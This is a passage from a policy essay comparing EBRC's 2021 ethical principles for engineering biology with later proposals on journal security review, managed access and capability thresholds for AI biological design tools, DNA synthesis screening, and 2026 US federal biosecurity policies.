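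Other commitments, such as the promise to do research that benefits society, are as broad as anything in EBRC's list. Each signatory is to carry out the commitments in ways "appropriate for them", and the text doesn't provide for anyone to check, even where a commitment could be checked. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, a signature does not imply the endorsement of the signatory's institution, so even the promise about DNA doesn't bind a university's purchasing office.

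A workshop in January 2025 built on the commitments, and Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025) published its recommended actions for scientists, policymakers and funders in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. Progress on the software itself looked slower. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review from February 2025, found that built-in safeguards in biological AI tools were still underdeveloped.

### *Making Security Viral*

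EBRC itself had moved towards specific rules earlier, in February 2022, when *Making Security Viral* (Mackelprang, Adamala and colleagues, 2022) proposed that journals check some papers for security risks before publishing them. Nine of its 18 authors had also worked on the 2021 paper, but Zoloth and Charo, the 2021 paper's ethicist and law professor, were not among them. In substance, the article is the next step from ethics to security practice, although it doesn't cite the 2021 paper and wasn't presented as a follow-up.

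Mackelprang and colleagues were responding to a paper published in *Nature Protocols* in early 2021, which gave step-by-step instructions for building SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in the laboratory. They think protocol papers are generally a great asset, but they argued that this one could let people with bad intentions, little training or no suitable laboratory produce live virus at a time when most of the world had little access to vaccines.

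Their strictest proposal is a compulsory safety and security review for protocols that describe how to synthesise highly transmissible viruses that cause serious disease or death. The editor would recruit three to five reviewers who can judge security, because experts often disagree about biological threats and one or two opinions are not enough. The reviewers would assess how much danger the protocol adds beyond methods already published, and whether an effective vaccine or controls on materials reduce the risk. They would usually ask for revisions, such as explicit warnings, but could also advise the journal to reject the paper or wait until vaccines and treatments are more widely available.

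If the journal decides to publish, the paper should include an account of the review. Mackelprang and colleagues concede that such statements may become boilerplate and may attract people who want to cause harm. They reply that the statements would also alert the authorities and encourage authors to take precautions earlier, because they know a publisher will ask.

For the rest of engineering biology, they suggest a short questionnaire at submission. Authors would state whether they had identified any security concerns, who had evaluated them, what they had done to reduce the risk, and whether another journal had rejected the work on security grounds. Journals would publish the answers. Editors and reviewers would also get questions, including some about less obvious hazards, such as a method that makes a class of toxic chemicals easier to produce.

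This is much closer to a working rule than the Statement's duty to communicate misuses, because it specifies who asks, who answers and when, and an editor can refuse. It also establishes who decides when openness conflicts with preventing harm, at least for the most dangerous protocols.

A journal has power only over the papers submitted to it, however. An author who dislikes the questions can submit elsewhere or post a preprint, a version put online before peer review. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* cites a study in which only 68% of preprint servers did any screening, and not all of that screening covered misuse. Mackelprang and colleagues accept that universal enforcement is not feasible. They propose a low-cost pilot at one or more journals, and perhaps a consortium of journals like the one DNA companies formed.

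A review at publication also comes late. Greene and colleagues asked participants to rate, from one to five, how burdensome it would be to deal with the risks of releasing information. The average rating rose from 2.4 at the design stage to 3.3 at the writing stage, when the work is finished and a career may depend on publishing it.

Training and funding can reach a project sooner, and Mackelprang and colleagues recommend both. EBRC's Malice Analysis workshops already offer training, using a framework adapted from a 2018 National Academies report. Funders could ask applicants for plans to reduce risk, follow those risks through progress reports, and require publication in journals that screen for security. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some funders have since begun asking applicants how they will prevent misuse, and NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) lists rejecting a proposal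 as one possible response to risk. A researcher who loses a grant this way knows who made the decision, which EBRC's good-standing clause does not ensure.

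## From the principles to recommendations on AI biological design tools

Three EBRC documents from 2023 to 2025 deal with the security of AI in biology. Mackelprang co-edited one and co-wrote another. The documents' citations offer little evidence that their recommendations built on the 2021 paper, though the recommendations themselves offer slightly more.

### One footnote

EBRC's *Security Considerations at the Intersection of Engineering Biology and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a white paper that Mackelprang compiled and edited with Charlie Johnson, an intern, and Wilson Sinclair, a postdoctoral scholar. It cites the 2021 paper once, as further reading in a footnote. The footnote states that EBRC's members mostly do technical research, that other people may see the risks and benefits differently, and that communities should have more chances to join the discussion. The editors used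 the 2021 paper as a reference on public engagement, and none of their security proposals depends on it.

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for advice on AI models for chemistry and biology. EBRC replied on 3 December with the unsigned *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), to which members of the Security Working Group contributed. The document doesn't mention the 2021 paper, but it suggests teaching the proper use of these models in ethics or safety courses, which resembles the Statement's reliance on bioethics training.

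The third document, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), also omits the 2021 paper from its 46 references. Sebastian Rivera was then a postdoctoral researcher at EBRC. Only his name is on the cover, but the authorship page also lists Mackelprang. The text is in the first person singular, so the arguments are probably mainly Rivera's, with Mackelprang sharing responsibility for them.

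The missing citations don't prove that the principles had no influence, because people who write for security officials tend to cite security reports, and people also share ideas in conversation. Aurand, the second author of the 2021 paper, reviewed Rivera's draft, and Ellington, who also co-wrote the paper, was one of the ten experts Rivera interviewed. Johnson was a doctoral student in Ellington's laboratory. A better test is whether the recommendations resemble the principles in ways that would be unlikely if nobody had used them.

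### Screening and a forum, 2023

The 2023 white paper covers AI that designs proteins and larger biological systems, robotic laboratories that run their own experiments, and large language models. The editors say that EBRC's members could not agree on every topic. Their general view is that AI speeds up harmful projects much as it does useful ones, by reducing the number of experiments needed to reach a working design.

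EBRC nevertheless rejects restrictions on developing design tools. Many of the tools are open source and used worldwide, so EBRC considers it "impossible" to restrict them effectively. It also argues that trying would slow research, keep small laboratories and start-ups out of the market, and put American leadership in biotechnology at risk. The first argument is about feasibility and the others are about harm. This distinction matters because a workable restriction that did some harm might still be worth having if the tools became dangerous enough.

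EBRC would rather strengthen the barrier between a design on a computer and a physical product. It wants the US government to invest in synthesis screening that can recognise harmful functions, and to consider paying DNA companies to use it. It suggests having a person approve designs in robotic laboratories before the machines build them. It also asks researchers to watch for unusual work in their own and neighbouring laboratories and to know whom to tell, while guarding against bias and discrimination. This last request is closest to the Statement, which also depends on alert researchers.

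The main recommendation is a regular international forum, hosted by industry or universities with government support. Its members would look for new security concerns, forecast how the technology will develop, and write guidelines and revise them with experience. They would also consider how the risks fall on different communities and regions, and community representatives would take part or give advice "where possible". This part closely resembles the 2021 principles on equity and communication, and it is where the white paper cites them.

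The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, convenes the AIxBio Global Forum, an international body already working on these questions. Mackelprang signed the forum's statement on biosecurity risks from AI in the life sciences. A signature is better evidence of a personal position than a credit on a consortium's white paper, though it doesn't show that Mackelprang wrote any of the text.

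### The dispute over managed access

By 2025 the debate had moved from whether anyone could restrict design tools to whether current tools justify restrictions. Managed access usually lets people run a model on the developer's servers through an interface, without receiving its weights. The developer can see what users ask for, limit how much they use the model and stop them retraining it. With open weights, anyone can copy and alter the model in private. The best argument for control is that no one can recall a model once its weights are released, while a mistaken restriction can be lifted later.

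Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for biological design tools "at this time", though it has clear security advantages. Rivera cites NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) among the works that discuss tighter controls on tools and their training data. Sarah Carter, the report's first author, was one of the experts Rivera interviewed.

Part of the reason is that university groups build many of these tools, and most of these groups could not afford to run servers for outside users. They would also have to build and maintain an interface and vet applicants, probably without extra funding or staff. Rivera doubts that they are equipped to judge who is trustworthy, and fears that their decisions would make access to science less equal.

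The other part is open science. Researchers often adapt a model to their own problem by training it further, which requires the weights. They also need the code to check a developer's claims. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, it withheld the code and limited users to ten submissions a day. A group of scientists complained in an open letter to *Nature*, which had published the paper, that even the peer reviewers had been refused the code. They also warned that others would waste effort rebuilding the model, as had happened with AlphaFold 2.

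Rivera also proposes a way around the cost objection, which weakens it. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have powerful computers and experience with classified work, and Rivera wants them to be able to host high-risk models, with different levels of access for different users. If the public paid for the servers and the vetting, a university group could no longer say that it couldn't afford control.

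Openness can also be partial. According to EBRC, DeepMind responded to the complaints by releasing AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use and letting academics apply for the weights. The developers of ESM3, a family of protein models, published the smallest of three versions and offered the larger ones on request. Both are mild forms of managed access that still let researchers work with the models.

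Rivera's remaining point is that experts don't agree on which threats these tools create. Without that agreement, a developer can't tell which models to restrict or whom to keep out. This is a good reason not to restrict every tool, but it doesn't justify confidence about any particular tool, since an unexamined risk may still be large. Rivera seems to recognise this, expecting that tools which deserve stricter handling will probably appear in the near to medium term. The judgement about "current" tools dates from September 2025, and somebody would have to repeat it for each new generation.

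The position on training data changed within a year. In 2024 EBRC thought controlling access to publicly developed datasets was probably not feasible, because it would require a cultural shift among researchers worldwide and some would recreate the data. Rivera supports tiered controls, but only for data that are sensitive or could have serious consequences. Rivera wants this restricted category to stay small because data that might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous may also help others develop a vaccine.

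The model is All of Us, a US health research programme that links people's genomes to their medical histories. It has public, registered and controlled tiers. For the upper two, a university or company must accept responsibility for its users, who take training, pass an examination and agree to a code of conduct. They describe each new project but apply for access only once. All of Us also provides computing, so researchers can analyse the data on its own systems and the programme can see some of what they do.

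### Compute and capability thresholds

Any rule for high-risk models needs a way to identify them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded, used compute thresholds. Developers had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. The reasoning was that more computation generally produces a more capable model, which may be more dangerous.

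Rivera shows how badly this can work in biology by comparing two models:

- AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train, which puts it above the biological threshold.
- RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, or about one part in 470 of the threshold.

The order would therefore have covered the model that predicts structures but not the one that designs new proteins, although Rivera thinks design could have more potential for harm. Lowering the threshold enough to cover RFdiffusion would also cover any harmless model of the same size. Size also doesn't guarantee performance. On a public test of how well models predict the effects of mutations, a small model called GEMME ranked tenth of 72, ahead of some much larger ones.

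Two models and a ranking are enough to show that this threshold was a poor filter for biological tools, but not that compute is useless as a signal. Rivera prefers capability thresholds, which EBRC had already recommended in 2024. Rivera takes examples of worrying capabilities from the National Academies, such as designing new viruses that can replicate and inferring from genetic data how harmful or transmissible a pathogen is.

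A capability threshold measures something much closer to the danger than computation does, but it is far harder to use. Developers can estimate computation before training starts, but they may not know what a model can do until someone tests it. Few suitable tests exist for biological tools, and the tools' inputs and outputs vary so much that one test will rarely work for all of them. EBRC adds that harmful capabilities are difficult to predict, and that a precise public list of them could be hazardous. Rivera wants NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to bring researchers, companies and officials together to define the thresholds and develop tests. The rules that depend on those thresholds can't operate until this is done.

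### From researchers' judgement to government duties

Those rules are the largest departure from the 2021 paper. Its authors asked researchers to weigh benefits and harms and left the weighing to them. In 2024 EBRC proposed that a panel of AI and biosecurity experts should review applications for public money to build models that might cross a capability threshold. The panel could recommend tests or safeguards. Rivera goes further, and would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) define a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research and then require three things of federally funded projects in that class:

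- an institutional review of risks and benefits before the award
- a plan for reducing the risks, including cybersecurity
- tests for dangerous capabilities before release

Rivera suggests that the Department of Commerce could impose similar duties on private developers by making them report on such models and submit them for testing. Researchers would still exercise judgement, but an agency would decide when a review was due and could withhold funding. This system is consistent with the Statement's support for state oversight, but much more specific.

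Rivera also treats synthesis screening as one layer of several. Some protein designers argued at a January 2025 workshop that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and that making it work takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera agrees that this is true for now, but expects better tools to need less testing and would rather catch a threat at the design stage than wait for a physical product. Neither screening nor the safeguards inside models are reliable enough to work alone. For screening, Rivera recommends NIST standards for AI-generated sequences, research on predicting what a protein does, and an independent body, with authority from Congress, to test DNA suppliers.

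The table sets the recommendations beside the six principles. The pairings are an interpretation, which neither EBRC nor Rivera offers.

| Principle in the 2021 paper | Closest AI recommendation | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Seek benefit | Keep controls in proportion, so that useful tools can develop (2025) | Well |
| Weigh benefits against harms | Review defined high-risk work before funding and release (2025) | Well, though government decides when |
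| Equity and justice | Consider how risks fall on different communities (2023); provide public computing and data (2025) | Well in 2023; in 2025 mainly for researchers |
| Share early-stage results | Leave most current tools without managed access (2025) | Well, with exceptions the principle lacks |
| Freedom of inquiry and informed consent | Control access to human health data in tiers (2025) | Partly, through privacy |
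| Open communication with those affected | Include or consult communities in an international forum (2023) | Well in 2023; little in 2025 |

Screening, the proposal that EBRC and Rivera both press, has no row, because the Statement deals with misuse outside the six principles.

The meaning of equity also narrows. In 2023 EBRC asked what level of risk was acceptable and for whom, a question that concerns everyone. Rivera mostly uses equity to argue against restrictions, on the grounds that they would favour well-funded laboratories. Rivera wants to consult people from universities, industry and government about dangerous capabilities. If the 2021 principles had been the starting point, the communities in the 2023 footnote would probably have been consulted too.

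The principles on benefit, harm and openness fit the AI documents better, but almost any group of biologists would want to protect useful research and share results. The layered approach is also common. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also treats biological data, AI tools and synthesis screening as separate parts of prevention. The 2021 paper and the AI documents share an outlook, but the only evidence of a stronger connection is one footnote about public engagement.

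### US policy in 2026

Two federal policies from 2026 overlap with these recommendations. Both carry out an executive order issued in May 2025, four months before Rivera's white paper. The order directed OSTP to revise the rules on dangerous research and on screening. EBRC commented on the screening revision in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), so officials had its advice. That doesn't show they followed it, since many other groups wanted similar changes.

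The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the work meets or might meet this definition. Possible cases go to a review body at the researcher's institution, and an independent federal panel then examines them before any award. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher who answers falsely can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. At least for this kind of work, federal policy thus has a counterpart to the Statement's duty to weigh harms, and it specifies who judges the research and sets a penalty.

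The policy also encourages journals to consider stricter review of such papers, much as *Making Security Viral* had proposed for dangerous protocols.

The July policy is much less demanding about AI. It covers projects that would build or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer. But the U.S. Government does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could design new agents, unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. OSTP will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Rivera had wanted to add a definition of high-risk computational research to the 2024 policy on dual-use research. The July policy, which replaces it, contains no such definition and doesn't require anyone to test a model before release.

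The screening policy of 5 November is a closer match. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a NIST-verified system. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that such a system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

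Until now, the government relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now write the standards and test both screening systems and suppliers. Rivera had asked for NIST standards and independent but voluntary tests, so the policy is stricter on testing than the recommendation. Rivera also wanted officials to define dangerous sequences by what they do instead of which organism they come from. Under the policy, NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm that identify dangerous sequences.

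The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A later administration could also rewrite the policy. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier, with NIST testing screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Another gap involves the developers of design tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on these developers.
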